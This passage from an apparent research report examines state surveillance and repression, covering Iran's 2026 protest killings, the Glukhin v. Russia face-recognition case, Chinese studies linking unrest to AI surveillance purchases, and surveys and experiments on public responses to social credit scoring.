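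Other penalties ranged from fines to flogging. A human rights group counted at least 618 arrests under the Noor plan in 2024. Courts accepted pictures from the police as evidence. The authorities also closed cafes, restaurants and offices that did not enforce the rule. A harsher law, with prison terms of up to ten years, was due to take effect on 13 December 2024, but a day later the Supreme National Security Council announced that the law had been suspended. Officials had already begun to apply some of the law's measures.

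Al-Monitor (2025) noted that some women were defying the headscarf rule, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the cameras had failed to stop this even before the uprising of 2026. Nobody seems to have measured how many women went uncovered before and after the apps and cameras were introduced. The surveillance did not produce full obedience, but it may have made many women more careful about where they took off their scarves.

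### The killings of January 2026

On 28 December 2025 Iranians began protesting about a collapsing currency and worsening living conditions. The protests soon spread to all 31 provinces, and protesters called for an end to the system of government. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) documents the official response day by day. President Masoud Pezeshkian at first spoke of listening to the protesters. On 3 January Ali Khamenei, then the Supreme Leader, said rioters should be "put in their place".

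On the evening of 8 January, with millions of people on the streets, the government cut off the internet and phone networks. The killing increased sharply soon afterwards. The next day the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint". Witnesses in Tehran and two nearby cities saw them fire shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns into crowds.

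The group Iran Human Rights could date most of the deaths it documented, and about 91% of those (3,356) occurred on 8 and 9 January. It says many people who went out on the second night did not know how many had died on the first, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *أكثر من 4200 قتيل في قمع احتجاجات يناير بإيران*. At the worst moment of the crisis, the government chose to cut off communications and shoot people. The shutdown must have hampered the state's own surveillance too, because it cannot text warnings to drivers when the mobile network is off.

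There is no reliable total for deaths in the Iran protests. The UN's special rapporteur on Iran, Sato (2026), in *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, compares the official figure with a much higher count by the Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA). The Spokesman-Review's *Iran protest deaths seen rising with one estimate topping 20,000* reports what Iranian doctors told Sato. The highest figure comes from Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based abroad, and Prothom Alo's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000* repeats it as an unverified claim.

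| Origin of the figure | Date in 2026 | Deaths | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 21 January | 3,117 | All deaths, including security forces |
| Iran Human Rights | September | More than 4,200 | Victims it could identify, as a minimum |
| HRANA | 15 February | 7,015 | Confirmed deaths, with 11,744 more under review |
| Reports from doctors | January | At least 20,000 | An estimate |
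| Iran International | January | More than 36,500 | An unverified claim |

The best-supported minimum death toll is about 7,000. HRANA's total would have been 18,759 if every case under review had proved genuine. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* gives figures from less than three weeks earlier, in late January, when an agency that was evidently HRANA had confirmed 6,221 deaths and was investigating another 17,091, a total of 23,312. The total fell by about 4,500, perhaps because the agency removed duplicates. This drop is a reason to be cautious about totals above 20,000, although the shutdown and threats against families have surely kept some deaths off every list.

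In September the UN mission declined to give a total, but said it had "strong grounds to believe" the real number was well above the government's. The mission's findings include murder and torture as crimes against humanity (summarised in Center for Human Rights in Iran, *UN*, 2026). Iranian officials blame much of the killing on terrorists, the United States and Israel. Some protesters did burn vehicles and vandalise a mosque, but verified videos show armed security personnel shooting at crowds from rooftops.

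### One man and a cardboard figure

The Russian case concerns a single harmless protester, and much more is known about what the police did, because he took Russia to court. Moscow fitted more than 3,000 street cameras with live face recognition in 2017 and extended the technology to the metro in 2018. By September 2020, all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had it.

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner that said so. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), an anti-extremism unit that monitored the internet had found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel by the next day. The pictures did not give his name, but by 26 August the unit had his name and address. On 30 August officers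 went to his home, missed him, and arrested him about an hour later at a metro station. Glukhin says they told him the cameras had recognised him.

After the arrest, the unit asked for twenty minutes of recordings from each of 22 cameras at one station, more than seven hours in total, and searched them for pictures of him. A Moscow court then fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to give notice that he would demonstrate with a "quickly (de)assembled object".

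The police never recorded using face recognition, and Russian law did not require them to. The European Court inferred it from how quickly they had identified Glukhin, the lack of any other explanation, and the government's failure to deny it. That inference is reasonable for a court when a government won't answer its questions. But someone who knew Glukhin's face could also have named him within two days, so it remains unclear how much the software contributed.

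In July 2023 the court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his freedom of expression and his right to private life. It found that Russian law put no limit on the kinds of cases in which police could use face recognition, and it knew of no rules on who had to authorise a search or how long the police could keep the results. It considered live recognition especially intrusive and found no pressing need for it against a peaceful man accused of a minor offence. It awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

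In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights objected to police using face recognition on protesters without detailed rules and safeguards (Cocito, 2024), but it did not prohibit the technology. The judgment probably changed nothing in Moscow, since Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022 and had stopped communicating with the court six months before that.

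The court also drew on a 2022 report by OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project that records arrests of protesters. In 2018 OVD-Info counted 219 detentions after a protest had ended, mostly of one or two people per event. Police began making such detentions widely in 2020, and later took people from their jobs, university classes and, in one case, a school lesson. OVD-Info attributes the increase to face recognition and the monitoring of social networks. It admits that official documents rarely mention the technology, so much of its evidence is indirect, such as remarks by officers and the arrest of people who were not public figures.

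### Known people and unknown crowds

In each country, the authorities were most effective when they were already looking for specific people. Zhengzhou's officials knew who the depositors were, Iranian police had a number plate, and Moscow's anti-extremism unit had a photograph. Anastasopoulos and Lian similarly argue that AI can confirm the identity of someone the state already suspects but is far less reliable at finding unknown dissidents among millions of people, because dissidents are so rare.

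The cases are good evidence that surveillance can find people, but they offer little evidence on whether it can predict protest. None includes a forecast that turned out to be wrong. The health code was designed to detect infection risk and the Iranian app to detect uncovered hair, so there was no reason to expect either to predict an uprising over the currency. A proper test would compare police forecasts made before a protest with what happened, but police forces seldom publish such forecasts.

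Keeping a known person under control can also take a lot of people. Wang Quanzhang, a Chinese human rights lawyer released from prison in 2020, told the German broadcaster ZDF that 20 to 30 people surround his flat every day, in three shifts. Steimer reports in *Social Credit, Überwachung und KI* that Wang's bank card does not work and his payment app is repeatedly blocked. His case is extreme, but it fits Minxin Pei's emphasis on manpower, because China's cameras and databases have not replaced the people watching his flat.

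### Arrests after the protest

In these cases, the tools may have failed to stop people from protesting but made it easier to arrest them later. A government might be satisfied with that, particularly if the arrests discourage further protests.

The evidence for this is strongest in Russia. OVD-Info's report mentions charges brought more than six months after a protest, and the time limit for the most common protest offence is now a year. Someone who joined a protest in January may therefore spend the rest of the year not knowing whether they will be charged. In China, the authorities pursued some of the November protesters, but Anastasopoulos and Lian do not establish how police identified them. Police may have used phone records, cameras, informants or the protesters' own posts.

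Iran made far more arrests, though it is hard to say how many depended on advanced technology. One human rights organisation estimated that security forces had arrested more than 50,000 people by mid-February 2026. The judiciary had issued nearly 9,000 indictments by then. Officers checked phones in the street for pictures of the protests. As in Henan, the authorities also used information collected for health purposes to police people. They searched hospitals room by room and seized lists of patients, so some of the wounded delayed treatment for days and arrived with badly infected wounds.

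Photographs can put protesters at risk months after a protest. HRANA's *January 2026 Protests* (2026) reports that intelligence agents arrested Mehdi Karimi on 18 June 2026. He was already facing prosecution over a photograph of him sitting on a chair during a protest in the western Iranian town of Malekshahi. Nothing in the report suggests that software identified him, and in a small town a neighbour could have done so.

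Arrests after the protests were clearly a large part of all three governments' responses, but Russia is the only case with good evidence that face recognition was important to those arrests. The arrests also weaken the argument that surveillance failed. If people stay at home next time because the police found their friends last time, the cameras have helped to prevent a protest. Estimating how often that happens would require a comparison across many places.

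### The protests that never happened

Crisis cases over-represent failures of surveillance because they begin with a crisis, the problem Dragu and Lupu warned about. If surveillance prevents nine out of ten planned protests, journalists and UN investigators write only about the tenth, often because the organisers of the others gave up before telling anyone.

The Henan case is a rare record of people whom a system stopped. Hundreds of depositors received red codes before they reached Zhengzhou, and they appear in the official count only because the scheme became a scandal. If Feng's office had picked thirty likely leaders instead of 1,317 depositors, the public might never have heard of the scheme.

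The individual cases that get publicity are also unrepresentative. Glukhin's lawyers pursued his case for years over a €283 fine, while most people would have paid and perhaps stayed away from the next demonstration. Case reports also miss some of surveillance's failures, such as a leaflet printer like Pavel, whom the police never notice and who has good reason to stay quiet. These gaps do not cancel out predictably. To find out how much surveillance reduces protest, researchers also have to study towns where no protests took place.

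## Statistical studies of surveillance, unrest and repression

*AI-tocracy*, by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), tracks 344 Chinese prefectures quarter by quarter, whether or not unrest occurred there. This avoids some of the bias in reports that focus on crises. The study finds that police buy more face recognition after unrest and, with less certainty, that unrest breaks out less easily in places that have bought more of the technology.

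### Counting unrest and contracts

To measure unrest, Beraja and colleagues used GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news articles around the world. It contained 9,267 relevant events in China between 2014 and 2020, which they sorted into protests, demands (such as for material aid or a change of policy) and threats (such as to boycott). Only about a quarter were protests.

To measure purchases, they searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals with any of 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms. They found 28,023 in which the buyer was a police force or another public security agency. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

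A contract shows that police bought something from a face-recognition firm, but not that they used it. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40% of the police contracts in Xinjiang, so it probably misses much of the apparatus described in the Xinjiang leaks.

### What police buy after unrest

The average prefecture signed 1.7 of these police contracts a quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (about 18.5 events), contracts in the next quarter rose by 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 of a contract. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest and fell back within a few months, so police were probably reacting to events rather than preparing for them.

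Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying face recognition, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new ones had desk jobs. This is some evidence against Minxin Pei's emphasis on manpower, because software seems to have replaced some patrols. But the evidence covers only police officers, and much of Pei's argument is about informants and neighbourhood staff.

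A fast-growing city might have both more disputes and more money for cameras, in which case unrest would not be why it bought them. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to help rule out such explanations. Suppose anger over unpaid wages is spreading across China, and workers in two similar cities plan to gather on the same day, but a thunderstorm keeps one group at home. If police in the dry city then buy more face recognition than police in the wet one, economic growth is an unlikely explanation, because growth did not cause the storm.

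Weather affects unrest in complicated ways, so the economists used a statistical procedure called LASSO to select the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest. This left them less room to try combinations until one gave the answer they wanted. The top combination was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere in China. When they counted only the unrest that this method predicted, the rise in police contracts was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

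That higher figure is partly due to chance. The procedure splits the data at random, and when the economists repeated it with 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24. This is close to the 0.2 from the simple comparison, so the basic finding looks sound.

The weather is also less random for this purpose than the example suggests. Weather alone does not strongly predict local unrest, and the method works only when it is combined with unrest elsewhere, which is not random. Places with thunderstorms might respond differently to a national wave of protest for another reason, such as many of them being in the industrial south.

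### Does face recognition reduce unrest?

Police buy surveillance where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look like a cause of it. MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* notes that the economists "cannot directly estimate the effect" for this reason. They instead tested whether the kinds of weather that usually bring unrest had a smaller effect where police had already bought a lot of face recognition.

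Unrest-prone weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest where police had more face recognition technology. With an average stock of the technology, a one-standard-deviation change towards such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations, or about 17 events. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, the same change raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, or about 13 events.

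| What a prefecture had more of (by one standard deviation) | Change in the effect of weather | Standard error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition | −0.23 | 0.12 | 25% |
| Police face recognition and cameras together | −0.57 | 0.23 | 62% |
| Face recognition bought by other public bodies | −0.04 | 0.03 | 5% |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | −0.01 | 0.02 | 1% |

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In the version with the most economic controls it is 28%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to about 54%, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to a halving. The event counts are also very uneven. They average only 2.4 per prefecture per quarter, so a few places with a great many events must account for much of the variation, and seventeen extra events in a quarter would be extraordinary in most of China.

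The finding concerns how sharply unrest reacts to the weather, not how much unrest there is. In average weather, a prefecture with one standard deviation more police face recognition had about 0.15 fewer unrest events a quarter, or 6% of the average. With all the economic controls, the difference shrinks to about 0.04 events and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Prefectures with more face recognition and cameras combined actually had more unrest in average weather. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so these comparisons may hide a real benefit to them. Still, the study is better evidence that face recognition helps police contain flare-ups than that it makes a place calmer overall.

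Public banks, hospitals and schools also buy face recognition, which allowed a placebo test. If places that readily adopt new technology were just better governed, these purchases should also go with a weaker response to the weather. The reduction was only 5% and may well be zero. Recent unrest made no difference either, so protester fatigue does not seem to explain the result.

The placebo test is helpful but not decisive. If the police and placebo estimates are treated as independent, they differ by about one and a half standard errors, and researchers normally require about two before calling a difference statistically significant.

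A more basic weakness is that the stock of face recognition, unlike the weather, does not vary by chance, because police chose to buy it. A police chief who orders it after a riot may also recruit informants, pay off the people who complained and detain the organisers. Beraja and colleagues found that neither police hiring nor local leaders' prospects of promotion explained the result, but informants and quiet pay-offs are much harder to count.

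### Unrest that never reaches the news

GDELT can only include what journalists report. If cities with more surveillance also censor more news of protests, unrest there will appear to fall even if the number of protests hasn't changed.

Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, give similar counts. They add that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, although censors presumably care more about some of these than others.

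These are reasonable answers to the worry about censorship, but they don't address how quickly police can respond. Police with good cameras might break up a gathering within ten minutes, before anyone writes about it. The data would then show no unrest, although people had come out to protest. The difference might not matter to a ruler, but it matters to anyone asking whether surveillance makes people obedient or only helps the police reach them sooner.

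### The feedback between police and industry

In its second half, *AI-tocracy* examines firms whose first police contract came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. The economists call these contracts politically motivated but acknowledge that they can't observe the motive. Two years after the contracts, the firms had produced about ten more software products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as a system for shops.

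Police contracts probably help firms develop more products by giving them data. A firm that works for the police may gain access to huge numbers of faces and identities that it could not have collected itself, and it can use what it learns in other products. The contract also brings in money. To separate the effect of police work from that of government work in general, Beraja and colleagues compared these firms with others whose first contract came from a non-police body in places with similar levels of unrest. The police suppliers produced about ten more products. Adjusting for the size of the firm and the contract reduces the difference to four, with a margin of error that includes zero. Beraja and colleagues consider this adjustment too strict, because a contract's value is one of the ways it helps a firm. The difference of four is statistically significant when they use the weather to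 predict which places had unrest.

The findings suggest a loop in which unrest leads police to buy face recognition, the purchases help police contain unrest and help firms improve their products, and the better products strengthen the regime. This challenges the common view that dictatorships are bad for innovation. A strong enough loop could be one route to lock-in.

The last step is the least certain. Beraja and colleagues show that firms released more software, but not that police who bought the newer software controlled unrest any better. The number of products is also only a rough measure of innovation, because a firm can split one program into three, though the result holds when they count only new products and major upgrades. They write that they do not think China's stability comes mainly from AI, or that its AI industry is rooted mainly in repression.

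### More arrests and slower growth in welfare

A ruler who can't tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to spend heavily to keep everyone fairly content. Being able to identify the committed opponents might let the ruler arrest them and spend less on everybody else. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) tested this idea with data on nearly 3,000 Chinese counties and city districts.

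Xu studied the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase, completed in 2005, linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafes and stations, and added tools for monitoring the internet. An official in Sichuan told Xu that when a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. A second phase added street cameras, which about 660 pilot counties and districts received in three waves between 2008 and 2012.

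Because places got these systems at different times, Xu could compare changes in counties that had them with changes in counties that did not. If police spending rose by 30% in the first group and 20% in the second, Xu would attribute the 10-point difference to the system. This assumes that spending would have risen by the same percentage in both groups without the system.

Xu estimates that spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6% to 11.6% more in counties where the first phase was complete. The range comes from two statistical methods whose errors run in opposite directions, so the true figure should lie within that range if either method's assumptions hold. The increase does not include the cost of the Golden Shield itself, because the central government paid for most of it.

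The main doubt is about which counties had the system. Xu counted a county as having it if it was in one of about 40 prefectures whose police the ministry had commended in 2006 for excellent work on the project. A commendation may also reflect an ambitious or well-connected police force that would have got more money anyway. The spending data end in 2007, so they cover only two years after the first phase.

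To study the street cameras, Xu used the political prisoner database of a US government commission on China, which had 4,531 usable cases from 2006 to 2017. Pilot counties detained about 0.1 more people a year than other counties. This is a large increase relative to the average of 0.13, but it would mean only about one extra prisoner per county every ten years, or about 60 a year across all the pilot counties. The real number may be much higher, because the database includes only people whose cases became known outside China.

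By 2017 the difference between the two groups had disappeared. Xu suggests that police may have already arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or that people had learned to hide, but he could not test either explanation. The second would be an example of the reactivity that makes Irena's clean-up hours a poor guide to her public spirit.

As Xu's theory predicts, welfare spending rose by about 31 million yuan less in counties with the first-phase system than in other counties, while police spending rose by about 29 million yuan more. Xu argues that counties were not simply moving money to the police, because the combined shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60% larger than the extra police spending.

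The evidence on actual services is mixed. In counties that got the street cameras, the number of hospital beds grew more slowly, by 2.4%, but the cameras had no detectable effect on welfare centres or the number of schoolchildren. Harvests of grain and oil crops also did worse. Xu treats harvests as a sign of government support for farming, but counties the ministry picks for city cameras may also be losing farmland to new buildings.

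Xu's finding that police budgets grew seems to conflict with *AI-tocracy*'s finding that police hired fewer people, but both could be right. The Golden Shield gave officers names to follow up, whereas face recognition may save patrols some of the work of watching a street. The studies also cover different years, and Xu's spending figures include courts and prosecutors. Together, the studies don't support the hope that better surveillance will lead a government to arrest fewer people.

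### Exports and the survival of dictatorships

China also sells this technology abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) reports that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and to get it from China. They are especially likely to do so after domestic unrest, which is also when Chinese police buy more of it. The National Bureau of Economic Research edition of the paper adds that AI exports from the United States show no such bias towards autocracies, and neither do China's exports of other advanced technologies.

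Governments tend to import surveillance technology while their countries' political institutions are getting worse in other ways. The technology may help governments weaken courts and elections, or those that have already decided to do so may buy cameras as part of the same plan. The timing alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Most governments that want such equipment could presumably find another supplier.

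Comparisons across countries have a similar problem. Dictatorships that rely more on digital repression tend to last longer, but secure and wealthy dictatorships can also afford more of it. These governments appear to use digital tools to make arrests and other traditional repression more effective rather than replacing it. This fits the extra prisoners in Xu's data and Dragu and Lupu's account of preventive repression.

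### Company scores in Zhejiang

The nearest thing to a statistical study of actual social scores, as distinct from cameras and police databases, is *China's Corporate Social Credit System*, by the legal scholars Lin and Milhaupt, which covers companies in Zhejiang province. When they did their research, Zhejiang was the only place in China whose government published the scores of local firms.

The paper compares each firm's score with its finances, board, links to the state and political connections. It counts a firm as politically connected if its executives held government positions, according to a presentation on the paper published by ECGI, a European network for research on corporate governance.

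The scores are supposed to measure whether a firm obeys the law and keeps its commitments. Firms with heavy debts scored lower, which makes sense because they are more likely to default. But Lin and Milhaupt found no significant evidence that profitable firms or firms with more independent directors scored higher. Politically connected firms did score higher, other factors being equal.

The connected firms gained their advantage in a category called "social responsibility", which rewards firms for winning government awards and contributing to causes the Communist Party approves of. Because the score bundles these with commercial conduct, a customer who sees a high score can't tell whether the firm pays its suppliers on time or has given generously to a Party campaign.

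A good score can help a firm win public contracts and borrow money, so even a firm without political connections has a reason to support the Party's causes. Lin and Milhaupt think the system could encourage loyalty in this way, but their comparison doesn't show that any firm changed its behaviour. Connected firms may have been winning awards and making donations long before anyone scored them.

Another possible explanation is that officials give awards to executives they know. The scores would then reflect personal connections, and the result would be closer to capture than to control by Beijing. The higher scores are consistent with either explanation. The finding also comes from a single province, and the national rules for evaluating companies that the government announced in March 2026 could change what counts towards a score.

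### Measuring the effect of a personal score

These studies give fairly good evidence that Chinese police respond to unrest by buying surveillance technology, and weaker evidence that the technology helps them contain unrest. None of them measures how being scored affects people. Police can use face recognition to find a protester without scoring anyone, and they can stop a blacklisted petitioner from travelling regardless of his reputation among his neighbours.

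The closest case to a measured effect on individuals is a political blacklist in Venezuela. In 2004 the government of Hugo Chávez obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and distributed them to officials in a searchable program called Maisanta. Xu cites a 2011 study by Hsieh and colleagues, who found that after the list came out, the earnings of the people on it fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. This shows that a blacklist can hurt the people on it, but not whether they, or anyone who saw what happened to them, became more obedient.

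The Chinese Supreme Court's total of debtors who paid doesn't show whether the court blacklist made them pay. Comparing listed debtors with others would also mislead, because courts are supposed to list only people who evade payment, and these people would differ from other debtors even if the list had no effect. Researchers could instead study courts that assign cases to judges at random and where some judges list debtors more readily than others. If debtors assigned to the stricter judges paid more often, the list would be a likely reason, provided those judges were not also stricter in other ways, such as freezing bank accounts.

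Xu's method could also be applied to city scores. The schemes that Chen and Grossklags counted began at different times, so researchers could compare changes in those places with changes in cities that had no scheme. Choosing what to measure would be difficult. Volunteering hours would be a poor measure because once they earn points, staff have a reason to record hours that previously went unlogged. Traffic offences or unpaid court debts would be better because other agencies were already recording them. The number of petitions would be the most informative measure of political obedience, but where a scheme punishes people for petitioning, local officials also have the strongest reason to hide the true number from Beijing.

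## Surveys and experiments on how people respond

When officials have a reason to hide how many people petition, researchers can ask residents directly. In the best-known survey on social credit, about 80% of Chinese internet users approved of social credit, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. The political scientist Genia Kostka called this approval surprisingly high in *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019). If the approval is genuine, many people may go along with scoring willingly, but that depends on what respondents had in mind when they answered and whether they felt free to answer differently.

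### What the 80% approved of

Kostka's team surveyed 2,209 people aged 14 to 65 between February and April 2018. The team offered the survey through apps and websites to more than 350,000 people, and about one in 160 took part. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *More than two thirds of Chinese take a positive view* (2018), the sample matched China's internet users in age, gender and region. But people who chose to answer questions about social credit may think differently about it from those who did not.

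Most respondents knew social credit as a commercial product. About 80% used a company's rating, most often Sesame Credit, while only 7% said they were in a local government's pilot scheme. MERICS's *China’s social credit systems are highly popular*, published by a German institute that studies China, reports that 43% lived in places with such a scheme, but only 11% of those people knew they were in it. They make up less than 5% of the whole sample, so roughly a third of the 7% who said they were in a pilot apparently lived somewhere without one.

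The survey is therefore good evidence that people liked Sesame Credit, but poor evidence about schemes like Meritown's. About 40% of city dwellers said a high score had spared them a deposit on things such as shared bicycles and cars. Approval was 82% in cities and 68% in the countryside, and it rose with income and education. Kostka thinks these people saw social credit as a source of benefits and a protection against fraud and unsafe food. Usefulness seems to matter elsewhere too. *State surveillance in the digital age* (Turha, Vrhovec and Bernik, 2024) surveyed 147 Slovenian social media users about a similar register, and those who thought it useful viewed it more favourably.

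Chuncheng Liu, one of the sociologists who studied Meritown, surveyed 1,173 urban residents in 2020. According to SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, he found high support for social credit overall, but less among Party members and others with closer ties to the state. Scoring may expose them to extra scrutiny, as it does officials in Meritown, which would explain their lower support.

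Students were also less enthusiastic than Kostka's respondents. In a survey conducted between December 2018 and April 2019 and reported in MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020), approval ranged from 41% to 57% among Chinese students and never exceeded 19% among German students.

### Telling students about repression

Xu, who studied the Golden Shield, joined Kostka and Xun Cao in 2019 to test whether support for social credit depends on what people have been told about it. They randomly assigned 750 students at three Chinese universities to four groups. One group read about social credit keeping order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about a citizen punished for criticising the government. A third group read both, and a control group read neither.

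SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* found that students' support for the system averaged 7.5 out of 10. Learning about its role in repression lowered support by 12%, to roughly 6.6, so the typical student still supported it. The drop was larger among students who got their information only from state media. Reading about the system's role in maintaining public order made no difference, presumably because everyone had already heard that argument.

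State media had told the public very little about the use of social credit for repression. The researchers classed about 18 (2.8%) of 646 reports on social credit from three major outlets as negative. Only one of those mentioned possible political repression, in a single sentence. Yet at least ten local governments had written punishments for petitioners or protesters into their social credit schemes.

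These results fit Tirole's expectation that governments will present a bundled score as a cure for mistrust. In a separate online survey of 2,028 people, those who trusted others less tended to support social credit more. In the same survey, 62% said they would look differently at a friend with a low score, or hesitate to think well of them. If they meant it, the stigma that Tirole's model depends on exists even among friends, who should be able to judge each other from experience.

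The 12% may understate how much the students minded, because being told that the government punishes its critics also gives a person a reason not to criticise it in the next question.

### Counting people who hide what they think

People who are afraid sometimes state political opinions they don't hold, which the economist Timur Kuran called "preference falsification". Ceaușescu's assembled crowds did this for years. In an article for Good Authority, Kostka and her colleagues wrote that they were confident it hadn't distorted their survey, because in-depth interviews gave similar results. This isn't very reassuring, since they conducted only 15 interviews, and a frightened person has less anonymity in a conversation than on an online form.

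A list experiment makes it harder to tell what any one person thinks. Suppose 90% of residents in Irena's city say they support the mayor when asked directly. Researchers then split 2,000 other residents into two equal groups at random. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking", and each person reports only how many she agrees with. The average is 1.60. The second group sees the same three plus "I support the mayor", and its average is 2.25. Since the groups were chosen at random, the extra 0.65 should come from the added statement. That puts the mayor's real support at 65%, and the other 25 points in the direct survey are preference falsification.

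Irena can answer "two" without revealing which two she means. But her answer reveals her views if she agrees with all four statements or with none, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would all accept or all reject. The method is also imprecise. If answers typically differ from the average by about one statement, the margin of error here is about nine percentage points either way, compared with just over one point for a direct question to 2,000 people.

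Researchers ran such experiments in China in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people each time.

| Statement | Agreed when asked directly (June) | Estimate from lists |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |

The lists also suggested that nearly 40% would not join a protest because they feared the consequences. When asked directly, only about 5% of all respondents, or 8% of those unwilling to protest, gave fear as their reason.

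When asked directly, ethnic minorities appeared more supportive of Xi than the Han majority did, but in the list experiments they were about 20 points less supportive. A government that relied on direct answers would have overestimated the loyalty of some of its most repressed citizens.

The exact numbers are uncertain, partly because earlier list experiments in China disagreed widely. One found no falsification, another found gaps of 5 to 14 points, and a third found gaps of about 25 points. A list experiment in Russia found that people overstated support for Putin by only 7 points. Respondents in a hurry may also undercount a longer list, which looks the same as hidden opposition. The researchers tried to limit this by focusing on people who finished in 5 to 25 minutes, and dropping inattentive respondents didn't change the results. The numbers could also understate hidden opposition, because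 people who think the authorities are reading online surveys may lie even when they report only a total.

These lists were about the Party and its leaders, not social credit. Taking 25 to 30 points off Kostka's 80% would leave 50 to 55%. But the real correction is probably smaller, because criticising Sesame Credit is surely safer than criticising Xi.

### Watching what one says

In Kostka's survey, 18% said they had changed what they posted on social media and removed contacts who might harm their own rating. This suggests that people adjust their social lives even to a mostly commercial score. However, respondents may misremember why they dropped someone, and the most cautious may not admit that they did.

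Experiments isolate causes better than surveys do. The political scientist Lauren Young found that making people even mildly afraid reduced their willingness to dissent. Together with the 40% who were afraid to protest, this suggests that much of the obedience in China may not depend on social scoring.

### Games with randomly assigned grades

In *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust*, Genevsky (2025) used a laboratory game to give some people a score and not others, which Meritown never did. Genevsky asked 1,116 online workers about their finances, moral conduct and social status, then gave those who would see scores a random grade of A, B or C that supposedly reflected their answers.

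The workers then played a game in groups of four. Each had a 50-cent bonus and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter tripled and shared out equally. Players got back only three-quarters of a cent for each cent they contributed, so each earned most by giving nothing, but the group earned most if everyone gave everything. When players could see each other's grades, they contributed 1.83 less on average (presumably cents, which would be under 4% of the bonus).

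The people in that comparison played first without grades and then with them, so they might have become less generous anyway. But Genevsky found the same pattern when comparing people who started with grades to people who started without them. In a second game, 773 students decided how much to entrust to a partner, and they sent 0.17 fewer credits out of ten when they saw grades. This small drop is weaker evidence because the only round without grades always came first.

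The evidence on how people treat those with low grades is more convincing. Players gave less to partners with poor grades, and players with an A did this most. Even when a partner had trusted them with the same amount, they returned about 0.4 credits less for each step down in grade. The grades were random, so the partner had done nothing to deserve this.

Finally, 557 students rated other players as possible partners after seeing their contributions and grades. A good grade helped, and players with poor grades got less credit for being generous. Genevsky concludes that the bias resists contrary evidence. By the paper's estimates, though, conduct mattered much more than the grade. Contributing everything instead of nothing raised a player's desirability by at least two points on a seven-point scale, while having an A instead of a C raised it by half a point to one point. This supports Tirole's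 view that scores lose power among people who can see each other's behaviour.

### Games with earned grades

Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags, in *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, tested grades that players could earn or lose, which, unlike random grades, could encourage them to behave better. They put participants, mostly students in Munich, into groups of four and analysed the results of 148 people. In each round, the computer paired group members at random and gave everyone ten units of money. One player in each pair could send some to the other, the experimenter doubled the amount sent, and the recipient decided how much to return.

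As in Meritown, everyone started with 1,000 points and grade A, but the points depended only on fairness in the game. A player who received 20 units and kept them all lost 38 points. Senders could look up a partner's grade before deciding. In one version players knew only their own grade, and in another they also saw their points and the cut-offs between grades. A comparison group had no scores, but players who behaved unfairly received reminders to be fair.

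| | Reminders only | Grade only | Grade, points and cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sent, out of 10 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 7.92 |
| Share returned | 52% | 59% | 67% |
| Earnings per round | 13.14 | 13.42 | 14.95 |
| Reduction in units sent to a C instead of an A | – | 3.5 | 6.7 |

Understanding the score made players fairer and more trusting, and made their groups richer. It also made players much harsher towards anyone whose score had fallen. Each version had only about a dozen groups, so a few unusually cooperative ones could account for part of the difference.

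The four Chinese city schemes that Chen and Grossklags examined did not tell residents their weightings, so they resemble the version that made people somewhat fairer but no more trusting. The earned grades probably explain why Loefflad and colleagues found benefits where Genevsky found harm, but the type of game may matter too. In another laboratory experiment with larger groups, cooperation declined steadily under every scoring rule the researchers tried.

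Neither Genevsky nor Loefflad and colleagues tested bundling, because no player had to do anything political to keep a good grade. Researchers could test it directly by deducting points from players who sign a petition against the experiment's rules and checking whether fewer people sign.

### Steering choices with rewards

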